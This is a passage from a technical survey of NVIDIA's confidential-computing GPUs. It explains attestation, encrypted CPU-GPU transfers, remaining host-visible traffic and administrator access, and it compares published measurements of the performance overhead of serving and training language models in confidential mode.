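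Servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians operate the machine remotely. The controller can normally read a lot of information from a GPU. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, confidential mode limits the controller to basic data about the GPU's health and disables the GPU's hardware debugging port.

The protected region restricts the GPU's own processors as well. Once a processor that runs kernels has accessed protected memory, the hardware stops it from accessing anything outside that region. A faulty or malicious kernel therefore can't copy a prompt into memory that the host can read. The copy engines can move data out, but their hardware encrypts it first. NVIDIA's engineers got the idea from an older GPU feature that prevents people from copying decrypted films.

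### Checking that the GPU is genuine

As in Graviton, the manufacturer burns a secret key into each GPU, and this key certifies the *attestation key* that signs the GPU's reports. NVIDIA's GPUs create the attestation key at startup from this secret key and hashes of their firmware, so changing the firmware changes the attestation key.

A verifier program in the CVM then checks the GPU:

1. It collects a chain of five certificates, which leads from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a tampered driver could supply a false one.
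2. It contacts an NVIDIA service to find out whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It requests a signed report from the GPU, with 64 records that contain hashes of firmware and settings.
4. It downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of the correct hashes for this driver and firmware, and compares them with the report.
5. If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state. CUDA programs can't run before then.

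The report also has to be new, since a host could otherwise present one that it recorded before tampering with the GPU. The verifier therefore sends the GPU a random number, which the GPU includes in the signed report (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, *ENCLAVEX*, 2026).

These steps show the CVM that the GPU is genuine. A remote customer still has to attest the CVM itself. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes an online service that checks the CPU's and the GPU's evidence together. The customer can then send secrets to the CVM, such as the key that decrypts the model. This normally happens once, at startup, so it doesn't delay individual requests.

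The customer relies on NVIDIA, which makes the chip, signs the closed-source firmware, publishes the correct hashes and runs the revocation service. A matching hash shows that the GPU has the firmware NVIDIA released, but not that the firmware is free of bugs.

### One transfer through the staging buffer

Suppose a serving program in the CVM needs to send the tokens of a prompt to the GPU. The GPU can't read the CVM's private memory, so the data take this route:

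1. The CUDA library encrypts the tokens with AES-GCM, using a copy engine's key for data going to the GPU and the next number from a counter.
2. It puts the ciphertext and its authentication tag in the staging buffer.
3. The copy engine fetches them over PCIe. It recomputes the tag with its own copy of the key and counter.
4. If the tags match, the copy engine writes the decrypted tokens into the protected region, where the model's kernels can use them.
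5. The output tokens return the same way under the key for the opposite direction.

As in Graviton, the counter lets the GPU detect messages that the host has repeated, dropped or reordered. Suppose the host records message 57 and sends it again in place of message 58. The copy engine ignores any number sent with the message and uses its own, which is now 58. The tag for message 57 doesn't match, so the GPU rejects the message. The changing number also makes identical prompts look different once encrypted.

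Each number has 96 bits, and Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software replaces the key before the numbers run out. Several channels can share a copy engine's keys but keep separate counters, so no two of those counters may ever produce the same number.

After step 4, the prompt, weights, activations and KV cache are all in plaintext in the GPU's memory, and the GPU computes on them at full speed. Like Graviton, NVIDIA relies on the GPU's package to protect the memory inside it. Gu and colleagues say that opening the package carries a high risk of destroying the chip.

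### From Hopper to Blackwell and Rubin

At first, a CVM could use only one Hopper GPU (an H100 or H200) in confidential mode, which isn't enough for a very large model. NVIDIA later added a *Protected PCIe* mode, which gives one CVM all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. NVIDIA says attestation in this mode also covers the switches.

Protected PCIe does not encrypt NVLink, because encryption would have slowed the links down on Hopper. When a model is split across eight GPUs, every all-reduce therefore sends activations between them in plaintext. All eight GPUs belong to the same CVM, so another customer can't use the links, but someone who taps NVLink or compromises a switch could read or change the data. NVIDIA's general threat model includes simple physical attacks of this kind on PCIe.

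Blackwell, the next generation, has encryption hardware for NVLink. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed support for up to eight Blackwell GPUs per CVM with encrypted NVLink, but that month's release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) included only a single-GPU mode for Blackwell. The multi-GPU mode arrived later, and a user confirmed in the thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* on NVIDIA's developer forum that it worked on servers with eight B200 GPUs and driver version 590. NVIDIA now lists the multi-GPU mode for the B200 and B300.

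Direct *trusted I/O* has taken longer to arrive. It would let the GPU read and write the CVM's private memory while hardware encrypts the PCIe link, eliminating the staging buffer and extra copying. The CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support it. Intel's version is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO.

NVIDIA's white paper lists trusted I/O as a Blackwell feature but also describes it as a future one. Gu and colleagues found from the release notes for driver 590 that Hopper and Blackwell still used the staging buffer. Linux gained initial support for encrypted PCIe links and device authentication in February 2026, with more to follow. In June 2026, Schambach and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA did not yet support trusted I/O on its confidential GPUs.

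NVIDIA describes Rubin as its third generation of confidential GPUs. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack combines 72 GPUs and 36 NVIDIA CPUs in a single protected domain, so a model can span the whole rack. NVIDIA says the rack has entered full production. It is less clear whether anyone uses its confidential mode yet, because only one of NVIDIA's customer examples names a GPU generation, and that example is about Blackwell.

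### What the threat model includes

In the reconstruction by Gu and colleagues, the attacker can tamper with PCIe traffic and the GPU's firmware, control the host's firmware, operating system and hypervisor, use the management controller, and unplug and reconnect the GPU. Customers have to trust the CVM, including the driver inside it.

Nertney and Mandakolathur also include attempts to install older, vulnerable software, as well as "basic physical attacks", such as inserting devices into the PCIe link or between the CPU and its memory modules. They exclude denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks like opening the chip's package.

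However, the GPU does not control the CPU's memory modules, whose protection depends on Intel and AMD. ANSSI found that hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from their security targets. NVIDIA therefore promises more than the CPU vendors it relies on guarantee, and this gap matters for the TEE.fail attack.

The white paper's passage on side channels covers the management controller, the debugging port and performance counters, but not kernel timing, which Hunt and colleagues used to guess encrypted images.

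### What the host can still see or change

Gu and colleagues identified and examined six kinds of traffic between the CVM and the GPU. The table separates what they observed from what they think an attacker might do with it.

| Traffic | What the host can observe | What might follow |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the system processor | Message headers and queue positions | Repeating, reordering or skipping commands |
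| Small data transfers by the system processor | Longer times for 4,096 bytes than for 256 or fewer | Learning the size of a transfer |
| Reports of memory errors | When a new report arrives | Little, because errors are rare |
| Memory shared by CPU and GPU | Queue and completion signals of the setup channel | Redirecting the security processor to other commands |
| Erasing GPU memory | The erase commands and completion signals | Faking a completion signal |
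| CUDA programs | Not known | Not known |

None of these experiments recovered a prompt, a weight or a key, but they show that Nertney and Mandakolathur exaggerate when they write that everything entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted.

The driver sends commands through one queue in unprotected memory and receives replies through another. Gu and colleagues recorded the commands inside the CVM, decoded them with a list of 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit, and examined the same memory from the hypervisor. The hypervisor could read the headers and the two positions that mark which message comes next, but not the contents.

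The host can easily find the queues. A table of 129 addresses gives the location of every part of them, and its first entry is the table's own address, so the host can search memory one 4,096-byte page at a time for a page that begins with its own address. Each message's header gives the number of blocks the message occupies. If there is more than one, the host can use the number to identify the type of command with high accuracy.

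The host can also change the queue positions, which threatens integrity as well as secrecy. Gu and colleagues argue that this could make the GPU repeat or skip commands, but they report no experiment that did so. If these messages use counters like those of the copy engines, the GPU should reject a repeated command. The attack is therefore only a possibility for now, whereas the headers are certainly exposed.

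The timing test covered 4,394 transfers between the driver and the system processor over the life of one CVM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, and those of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer. A host could use timing to tell a large transfer from a small one, but probably not 8 bytes from 256. Timing would reveal little more about bulk data such as weights, because the length of the ciphertext already reveals their size.

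The GPU signals that it has finished a task by updating a number in memory, called a *semaphore*, which the driver keeps checking. The security processor can decrypt data but can't encrypt it, so its semaphores stay in plaintext and the host can change them.

When the driver frees GPU memory, it sends the security processor signed commands to overwrite that memory. The host can read these commands but can't alter them. However, it could fake the semaphore so that the driver treats the memory as already erased. The damage would probably be limited, since the GPU serves only one CVM at a time and erases its memory before another customer gets it, but a leftover secret might still reach another program in the same CVM.

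The security processor also prepares 16 encrypted channels for managing memory that the CPU and GPU share. The queue for the setup commands is in plaintext, and the host could redirect it to its own commands. But the security processor checks a signature on every command, so Gu and colleagues expect it to reject forged ones. Once the 16 channels are running, their commands and semaphores are encrypted.

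The CUDA traffic matters most for a neural network because it includes the prompts and weights, the code of each kernel, the parameters of each launch and the queues that start the work. The closed-source CUDA library handles nearly all of this itself. Gu and colleagues intercepted its calls to OpenSSL, a common encryption library, and saw it use the keys for the copy engines and the security processor. They could not follow the data any further, so their account of how CUDA protects a launch is an informed guess, and they could neither confirm nor refute NVIDIA's claims about this traffic.

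The researchers recommend encrypting the headers and queue positions and hiding differences in timing. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but their paper includes no response from the company. NVIDIA may be working on one of the problems, since newer drivers have separate signing and encryption keys for erasing memory, though they do not yet use the encryption key.

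### What attestation does not prove

A successful check shows that a genuine GPU runs known firmware in confidential mode. The CPU's report adds a hash of the software that the CVM loaded at startup. Neither shows what that software does with the data.

A serving program can have the correct hash and run on a CVM and GPU that pass all their checks, yet still save every prompt to a log file on an ordinary disk, where the operator can read it. To rule this out, a customer has to inspect the program's source code, or trust someone who has, and confirm that the hash belongs to that code. The software also has to stay unchanged after startup, which the hash can't guarantee. The attestation reports could even come from a different machine, a weakness that TEE.fail exploits.

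Access to a running CVM is another problem. Many companies manage their applications with Kubernetes, which distributes packaged programs, called *containers*, across many machines. *Confidential containers* put each group of containers in its own CVM. In NVIDIA's recommended design, the model stays encrypted until the hardware passes attestation, and a key service then releases the decryption key into protected memory.

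But a Kubernetes administrator can still send commands to the containers, including kubectl exec, which opens a command line inside a running container, usually for troubleshooting. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator can use it to enter the CVM and read sensitive data with full privileges. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the command runs inside the CVM, where the data are readable. Attestation doesn't detect it, because the hardware and startup software haven't changed.

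### EnclaveX: giving the keys to one program

EnclaveX, the system that Schambach and colleagues propose, releases secrets to a single attested program instead of the whole CVM:

1. The customer attests a key service that runs in its own TEE. The customer then gives it a policy that specifies which program may receive which secrets.
2. When the CVM starts, a module in its operating system sends the key service the attestation reports for the CVM and the GPU. If they are valid, it receives a signing key.
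3. When the AI program starts, the module computes a hash of it, signs the hash and sends it to the key service.
4. If the hash matches the policy, the key service sends the program its decryption keys.

An administrator who opens a command line in the container starts a different program, which doesn't get the keys. EnclaveX also disables the operating system's functions for copying a program's memory to a file, because an administrator could otherwise search the copy for the keys.

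The extra check is fast. On a server with TDX and an H200, attesting the CVM and GPU took 1.16 seconds on average, and attesting the program took another 0.015 seconds. However, these times are for an incomplete version of the process. Schambach and colleagues skipped the signature check because Intel's library could not verify the signature of their pre-production system. They also ignored some GPU measurements that their verifier didn't recognize, and gave the module its signing key by hand.

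The paper reports no attempts to break EnclaveX. In the tested setup, EnclaveX doesn't encrypt the program's memory separately from the rest of the CVM. Its security depends on the operating system blocking every way for a privileged user to read another program's memory, and copying it to a file is only the most obvious one. Some members of the team work for Scontain, which makes the software EnclaveX uses to run and attest programs, so an independent test would be valuable.

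Administrators' access also depends on how the customer configures the system. Red Hat (2026), which sells a version of Kubernetes called OpenShift, says that confidential containers exclude cluster operators from the trusted computing base. But in *Chapter 3. Configure* of its product documentation, Red Hat says customers must at least disable OpenShift's oc exec command, which an administrator could otherwise use to access sensitive data. The default policy is permissive, and Red Hat warns against using it in production. In a development ticket, Red Hat called this default a significant risk and set the goal of replacing it with a restrictive one.

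The attack that Schambach and colleagues describe therefore works against a default installation, but a strict policy can block it without EnclaveX. The customer has to make sure, for example by including the policy in the attestation, that the administrator can't replace it. NVIDIA likewise says that confidential containers are isolated only if a policy is enforced and the workload is separated from the software that manages the cluster. NVIDIA also offers a "bare-metal" option, in which the customer runs the entire host. The customer then has to trust its own administrators and host software, but not the machine's owner.

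### Services that use confidential GPUs

By late 2026, companies were offering confidential GPUs mainly for running private models on customers' premises. The security company Fortanix sells a joint product with NVIDIA that protects a model owner's weights from the customer's operating system and administrators, and checks both the CPU and the GPU before it releases the model. NVIDIA reports that Deepgram, which makes speech software, works with Fortanix to protect its weights and customers' recordings in this way, and that Dell and SpaceXAI use Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights and business data on companies' own premises. NVIDIA also describes a plan for its confidential GPUs to help expand Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple devices. The description of Fortanix's product comes from Fortanix, and the other claims come from NVIDIA's marketing.

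## Serving language models on confidential GPUs: the measured cost

Published measurements of confidential mode's overhead in serving language models range from about 1% to more than 100%. Most of the variation depends on how often the GPU communicates with the CPU or another GPU. The arithmetic runs at almost full speed because the data are in plaintext in GPU memory. But each exchange takes longer, however small it is, so the overhead varies with the software, the number of simultaneous requests and the number of GPUs.

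Some of the spread comes only from measuring the slowdown in different ways. If every token takes twice as long, delay rises by 100% but throughput falls by 50%.

Several of the main studies come from companies that sell confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) comes from Phala, and *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) comes from Tinfoil. NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs, has also published figures. All these companies benefit if the overhead looks low, although Tinfoil reports some of the highest figures.

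### Fast arithmetic, slow exchanges

Yin and Wang multiplied large matrices on a B300, one of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. In confidential mode, the GPU reached 99.8% of its normal speed. A chain of 96,000 multiplications that never involved the CPU took 0.1% longer in confidential mode than in normal mode.

Copying data from the CPU to the same GPU slowed from 55.5 to 11.3 gigabytes per second, because the CPU has to encrypt everything before it goes through the staging buffer. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid found that only about one CPU core at a time did this encryption for each GPU. Using more threads didn't help, and copies with 16 threads ran at about half the speed of copies with one thread. Yin and Wang reached 34 gigabytes per second, but only by running several processes at once.

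Confidential mode also makes copying from *pinned* memory slower than copying from ordinary memory. Programmers normally use pinned memory to speed up copies, because it stays at a fixed location and the GPU can fetch data from it directly, but a confidential GPU can't do this. In confidential mode, Verma and Drean measured 4 to 11 gigabytes per second from pinned memory and 15 from ordinary memory. Without protection, pinned memory was almost three times as fast as ordinary memory.

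Bandwidth hardly matters for an ordinary chatbot, because the weights and the KV cache stay in GPU memory and each decode step moves only a few kilobytes. The fixed time each command takes matters much more. On a B200, a kernel launch took 3.45 microseconds with confidential mode off and 15.7 with it on. Verma and Drean reported 7.4 and 26 microseconds for a B300. On the older Hopper GPUs, they found that launches took only about twice as long in confidential mode.

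### One decode step on a Blackwell GPU

Asad and Grunseid used these launch times to explain the speed of a real service. They ran Qwen3.5-9B on one B200 with vLLM and eight requests at a time. Without protection, the service generated 1,772 tokens per second. Each decode step produces one token for each request, so a step took 8/1,772 of a second, or 4.51 milliseconds.

vLLM sends the GPU about 185 commands per step. If each takes 12 microseconds longer, the step should grow by about 2.2 milliseconds, to 6.7. The measured time was 6.79 milliseconds, and throughput fell to 1,179 tokens per second, a loss of 33%.

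The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Asad and Grunseid get 185 by dividing the measured delay by 12 microseconds and then say it equals the number of pieces into which vLLM splits the step.

Their synthetic test gives more direct evidence that the number of commands matters. Their imitation transformer can send its roughly 181 launches per step one by one or record them as a *CUDA graph*, a sequence of launches that a single command replays.

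| How the program launches kernels | Without protection | Confidential mode | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | 2.64 ms | 6.36 ms | 2.41 |
| Whole step in one CUDA graph | 2.50 ms | 2.59 ms | 1.04 |

The graph removes nearly all the extra time because the CPU sends one command instead of 181. vLLM already uses CUDA graphs, but it splits them at every attention layer, so the CPU still sends many commands. When Asad and Grunseid turned graphs off completely, vLLM generated only 246 tokens per second without protection and 127 with it.

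Multiplying the number of launches by 12 microseconds gives only a rough estimate of the added time. For the synthetic test, the estimate is 2.2 milliseconds, but the step with separate launches took 3.7 milliseconds longer. The time per launch also depends on the setup. With eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per launch.

A fixed delay matters less when each step does more work. At eight simultaneous requests, the delay added 50% to the time each step took. Asad and Grunseid expect this increase to fall to about 15% at the larger batch sizes of a production service.

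### Waiting for each token to come back

On an ordinary server, the CPU requests a copy of the new tokens at the end of each decode step and immediately starts preparing the next step, so the GPU always has work. In confidential mode, the CPU has to wait for the whole transfer to finish, even if it asked for the copy to run in the background. The GPU then sits idle until the CPU has prepared the next step.

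Asad and Grunseid measured the effect with SGLang, another widely used serving program. Qwen3-8B lost 34 to 39% of its throughput on one B200. With 64 simultaneous requests, the time per token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds, and the share of time the GPU was busy fell from 74% to 57%. Nemotron-3-Super lost only about 2%, because its design prevents SGLang from preparing the next step early even without confidential computing.

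The remedy is to let a separate CPU thread wait for the copy while the main thread prepares the next step. In one test, this change and related patches cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection. With the patches, Qwen2.5-72B lost less than 1% at up to 32 simultaneous requests. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, its median loss was 1.2% and its worst was 6.5%. Because Qwen2.5-72B is nine times the size of Qwen3-8B and takes longer per step, any fixed delay is a smaller share of each step, so the comparison somewhat overstates the patches' benefit.

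Yin and Wang found a related problem in vLLM on a B300. With 128 simultaneous requests, confidential mode reduced the throughput of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model by 26% and raised the time per token from 21.5 to 30.2 milliseconds. vLLM makes six small copies to the GPU in each step. Each copy took an average of 1.39 milliseconds in confidential mode instead of 0.03, which adds about 8.1 milliseconds per step and accounts for nearly all of the increase.

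Yin and Wang tried combining these copies, reusing the same memory and changing the graph settings, but none of this helped much. They then turned off vLLM's *asynchronous scheduling*, which prepares the next step while the results of the last one are still being transferred to the CPU.

| vLLM setting | Without protection | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous scheduling on (default) | 4,522 tokens/s | 3,550 tokens/s |
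| Asynchronous scheduling off | 4,153 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s |

The copies were slow because they had to queue for the same encrypted channel, so trying to overlap them added work and gained nothing. Turning overlap off recovers 57% of the lost throughput, and confidential and ordinary serving then differ by only about 1%. The rest of the loss comes from giving up the overlap, which also slows an ordinary server.

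Yin and Wang also moved the waiting to a separate thread, as in the SGLang patch. With 512 simultaneous requests, this raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, closing about half of the gap to the 6,020 reached without protection. Yin and Wang report closing up to 92% of the gap, but that figure is the patched server's throughput as a share of unprotected throughput.

Asad and Grunseid attribute vLLM's slowdown to launch overhead, while Yin and Wang rule that out. Both could be right about their own tests. With eight requests, the GPU finishes its work quickly and may have to wait for the next command. With 128 requests, a step takes over 20 milliseconds, so the CPU has time to send commands ahead. But Asad and Grunseid later cite the same vLLM result as an example of the blocked token copy, so their test doesn't separate the two causes.

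Confidential mode can also make software choose slow kernels. Many libraries compare several versions of a kernel using the GPU's event timers and keep the fastest. Confidential mode restricts these timers to limit timing leaks, so the comparisons become unreliable. NVIDIA has fixed this in FlashInfer, a library of kernels for language models, by using a different clock on the GPU.

*Speculative decoding* is another optimization that needs retesting in confidential mode. It guesses several tokens ahead for the main model to check together, which normally saves time but also adds exchanges between the CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that it increased the overhead of confidential mode on a single Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%.

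### Splitting a model across GPUs

On four B200s with encrypted NVLink, Asad and Grunseid found that large copies between GPUs lost 11 to 18% of their bandwidth. All-reduce speed fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second. They list this as a 10% loss, but the two speeds differ by 16%. Small messages slowed down more, with a short write taking 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

Verma and Drean attribute the delay in small messages to setup work in NVIDIA's closed firmware, which they could not examine. Encryption probably isn't the main cause, because the delay was similar on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt NVLink. They measured 9 to 13 extra microseconds per exchange on Hopper and 10 to 15 on Blackwell.

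Blackwell's confidential mode also rules out a shortcut available in ordinary servers, where the switches that connect the GPUs can add up partial results. The switches can't read the data in confidential mode, so the GPUs have to exchange the partial results and add them up themselves.

This overhead is greatest for models whose weight matrices are split among the GPUs (*tensor parallelism*), because every layer needs an all-reduce before the next can start. Other methods exchange less data or exchange it less often. *Data parallelism* gives different requests to different GPUs, and *expert parallelism* places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs.

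Asad and Grunseid tested MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, using a patched version of SGLang. Confidential mode reduced throughput by about 3% with tensor parallelism across eight GPUs and 1.5% across four. Four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so there was little benefit to running this model on all eight.

Verma and Drean found much larger losses with unpatched vLLM and Kimi K2.6, another large model. With a single request, confidential mode kept 59% of the ordinary speed on four B300s and 46% on eight. With 128 requests, it kept 73% on four and 68% on eight. They suggest running two copies of a model on four GPUs each instead of one copy on eight, if the model fits on four.

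The loss also depends on the lengths of the prompt and answer. During prefill, the GPUs exchange activations for the whole prompt at once, and the all-reduce delays the computation. A decode step exchanges far less. For MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs with 1,024-token prompts, the loss fell from 14.4% for 256-token answers to 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. The 1.1% figure comes from one pair of runs. When Asad and Grunseid repeated that test five times in each of two sessions, they got 3.6% and 2.8%.

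Longer prompts can raise or lower the loss, depending on how the GPUs share the work. With tensor parallelism, GPUs send more encrypted data as the prompt grows, while a fixed delay becomes a smaller share of a longer calculation. When two GPUs used tensor parallelism to share MiniMax-M2.7's attention calculation, the loss grew from 9.0% for 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% for 32,000-token ones. For Qwen3.5-397B, which ran without tensor parallelism, it shrank from 11.1% to 1.9%. These results fit this explanation, but the two tests also used different models and numbers of GPUs, so they don't isolate the effect of tensor parallelism.

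### Why the published figures differ

Two studies of the older H100 come from outside the companies that sell confidential computing. One is by Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich, who received funding and hardware from Intel. The other is *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), from Mozilla's Anonym team. The table compares their results with those for Blackwell. Each figure is the throughput lost relative to the same setup without protection.

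| Source | Hardware | Software and workload | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Patched SGLang, up to 32 requests | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Unpatched SGLang | 34–39% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Patched SGLang, 4 to 256 requests | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | vLLM, four models | 13.0–27.6% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | vLLM, 1 to 32 requests | 30–48% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Two models, heavy load | 15.0–17.5% |
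| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 | vLLM, Llama 2 7B | 4–8% |

Much of the difference among the Blackwell results comes from the serving program. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode increased time per token by only about 1% with a program NVIDIA had adapted for it, but by as much as 118% with vLLM. Load also matters. Yin and Wang measured a loss of only 1.1% when requests arrived slowly, at 1.19 per second, because the service had time to spare. Most of the figures from Phala and Tinfoil come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

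NVIDIA's headline figure for confidential mode is up to 98% of normal performance. The average loss across its 14 tests was 3.9%, so 96% would be a fairer summary. The tests used Qwen3.5-397B with NVIDIA's own patches. In the unprotected baseline, NVIDIA also left off an optional SGLang memory setting for communication between GPUs, so a fully tuned ordinary server might outperform confidential mode by a wider margin. The figures are credible for a well-configured service, but they don't describe performance with unmodified software.

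Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, calculated as a percentage of confidential throughput. The table gives these gaps as 15.0% and 17.5% of non-confidential throughput, the baseline the other studies use.

They also report that the wait for the first token grew by 21.8% and 27.8%. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 280 seconds without protection to 341 with it. Nearly all of this wait must have been time in a queue. The server produced about 1,459 tokens per second without protection, and the measured times imply answers of roughly 1,000 tokens, so it could complete about 1.5 requests per second, while the test sent ten per second. The longer wait therefore mainly reflects the lower throughput and doesn't mean that confidential mode slows the processing of each prompt by a fifth.

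Wang and colleagues' second experiment is more useful for planning because it kept a fixed number of requests in progress. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the confidential server reached its limit of 0.84 requests per second at 32 simultaneous requests. The ordinary server kept improving up to 40 simultaneous requests, where it reached 1.01 requests per second. They suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity for similar services and then testing with real traffic. They did not investigate which operations caused the slowdown.

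The best-known early result, now mainly of historical interest, comes from the 2024 paper *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*. Zhu, Yin and colleagues reported an overhead below 7% for most typical queries. Several of them worked at Phala, and the decentralized-computing company io.net helped fund the study. On an H100 handling one request at a time, Llama 3.1 8B slowed from 132 to 123 tokens per second, adding 0.55 milliseconds to the roughly 7.6 milliseconds each token took.

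Llama 3.1 70B showed no measurable loss in the same study, but it generated only one token about every 400 milliseconds (2.5 per second), so a delay of half a millisecond would not have been noticeable. With faster GPUs and software, the same delay is a larger part of each step. Yin and Wang found that one workload lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300, though the B300 ran a newer version of vLLM.

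### The price per token on a CPU and a GPU

A confidential GPU is far faster than a confidential CPU but costs much more to rent. Chrapek and colleagues compared the cost of generating a million tokens with Llama 2 7B on an H100 and on an Intel CPU with TDX, using Google Cloud's spot prices. Prompts and answers were 128 tokens each.

With one request at a time, the GPU cost up to 100% more per token than the CPU, because a single short request leaves most of the GPU's computing power unused. The difference shrank as the number of simultaneous requests grew, and the two cost the same at 128. With longer prompts, the GPU needed fewer simultaneous requests to match the CPU's cost. At four requests, doubling the prompt length turned the CPU's 86% cost advantage into a 10% disadvantage.

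These results support using a CPU for a small model with few users and short prompts, but not for large models, since Llama 2 70B was too slow on the CPU. The break-even point will have changed with cloud prices since 2025.

### When models and caches have to move

The slow encrypted copies become a serious problem when a service regularly moves large amounts of data between CPU and GPU memory. This happens when the service switches between models, when a model doesn't fit in GPU memory, or when the KV caches of many users take up too much of that memory.

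*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested one H100 that served three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters but could hold only one at a time. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher without confidential mode, so turning it on reduced throughput by 31 to 41%. Once a model was on the GPU, it processed requests equally fast in both modes, so the loss came from loading models. With a 40-second deadline, the confidential server finished about half the requests in time, compared with 70% for the ordinary server.

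Yin and Wang studied a service that moved users' KV caches to CPU memory and later restored them. Restoring a 1.1-gigabyte cache increased the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds on a B300. Turning off asynchronous scheduling reduced the wait to 413 milliseconds because the large copy no longer competed with the small copies of each decode step. In a separate test on an RTX Pro 6000, they moved less data by saving a piece of the cache to CPU memory only if the service had used it at least twice, which cut the wait from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds.

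They also cut the time to load GPT-OSS-120B from 287 to 8.4 seconds. Their loader uses eight encrypted channels in parallel and opens them before loading begins, because opening them takes about five seconds. In the paper's summary, they call the difference a 34-fold slowdown, but both times are for confidential mode, so the ratio doesn't measure how much encryption slows loading. An existing fast loader, fastsafetensors, took 36 seconds.

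### PipeLLM: encrypting data before the GPU asks for them

*PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest losses. OPT-66B needs about 132 gigabytes of memory, but the H100 used in the tests has 80. FlexGen therefore kept some layers in CPU memory and copied them to the GPU when needed. In confidential mode, the copying speed fell from about 64 to 6 gigabytes per second, and throughput dropped by up to 88.2%.

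PipeLLM reduces this loss by encrypting data in advance, while the GPU is still working on something else:

1. It watches the program's copies and recognizes weights and KV caches by their size.
2. It looks for a pattern and predicts what the program will copy next. FlexGen goes through the layers in the same order each time, and vLLM usually brings back the most recently paused request first.
3. It encrypts the predicted data on other CPU threads and keeps the result in the confidential virtual machine's private memory.
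4. When the program requests a copy, PipeLLM checks that the encrypted data match the request. If they do, it puts them in the staging buffer at once.

The data might change between steps 3 and 4, so PipeLLM blocks writes to the original memory. Any attempt to change it triggers an alert.

PipeLLM has to predict the right data and also send each message at the position it was encrypted for, because the encryption depends on the message's number in the sequence. Suppose the next number is 11, and PipeLLM has encrypted layers 5, 6 and 7 with the numbers 11, 12 and 13. If the program requests layer 6 before layer 5 in the same group of copies, PipeLLM can hold back layer 6 and send layer 5 first. If the program skips layer 6, PipeLLM sends a one-byte dummy message as number 12 and then sends layer 7 as number 13.

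But PipeLLM can't go back to an earlier number. If another message uses number 11 first, the encrypted copy of layer 5 is useless and PipeLLM has to encrypt the layer again. It leaves gaps in the numbering for small unexpected messages and fills any unused numbers with dummy messages.

| Workload on one H100 | Loss in confidential mode | Loss with PipeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| FlexGen, copying weights | 82.8–88.2% | Under 19.6% |
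| vLLM with OPT-30B, moving KV caches | 33.3–52.8% | 5.2–14.2% |

Most of the remaining loss comes from copies through the staging buffer, which reached only about 40 gigabytes per second even when the data were already encrypted, though this is still several times as fast as the usual confidential copies. Yin and Wang argue that the queue for the encrypted channel limits speed more than encryption does. PipeLLM's results suggest that single-threaded encryption is a major part of the problem for large copies on an H100.

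When Tan and colleagues made every prediction of the order wrong, PipeLLM's performance fell by only 8.3%. Dummy messages caused most of that drop, since the GPU kept computing while the data was encrypted again. The test moved KV caches, and OPT-30B itself fitted on the GPU. FlexGen copies weights almost constantly and leaves less idle time, so wrong predictions would probably slow it more.

The dummy messages create a new side channel. The host can't read them, but it can see when they are sent and so learn that the service is moving data and how often PipeLLM's predictions are wrong. Tan and colleagues say the security implications are unclear.

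Encrypting the weights once and reusing the ciphertext would be simpler, but current GPUs would reject it as a repeated message. Tan and colleagues suggest that future GPUs could support safe reuse for data that don't change, which would remove the need to guess.

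## Training on confidential GPUs: the measured cost

A GPU that holds a whole model can run inference without communicating with other GPUs, but training the same model on several GPUs requires them to coordinate the weight update after every batch. In *data parallelism*, a common arrangement, each GPU has a full copy of the model and computes gradients from its own share of the batch. An all-reduce then sums the gradients across GPUs so that every copy gets the same update.

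Training computes one gradient for each weight. For GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the gradients take up about 6 GB and cross the links between GPUs at every step. As in serving, most of the overhead comes from moving data and sending commands, not from the arithmetic.

### An all-reduce on three GPUs

NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, usually performs this all-reduce by passing data around a ring. Suppose three GPUs have the gradients (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), and each needs the total, (12, 15, 18). In each of four steps, every GPU sends one entry to the next GPU in the ring. The receiver adds its own entry to the one that arrives in the first two steps, and stores the finished total for that entry in the last two.

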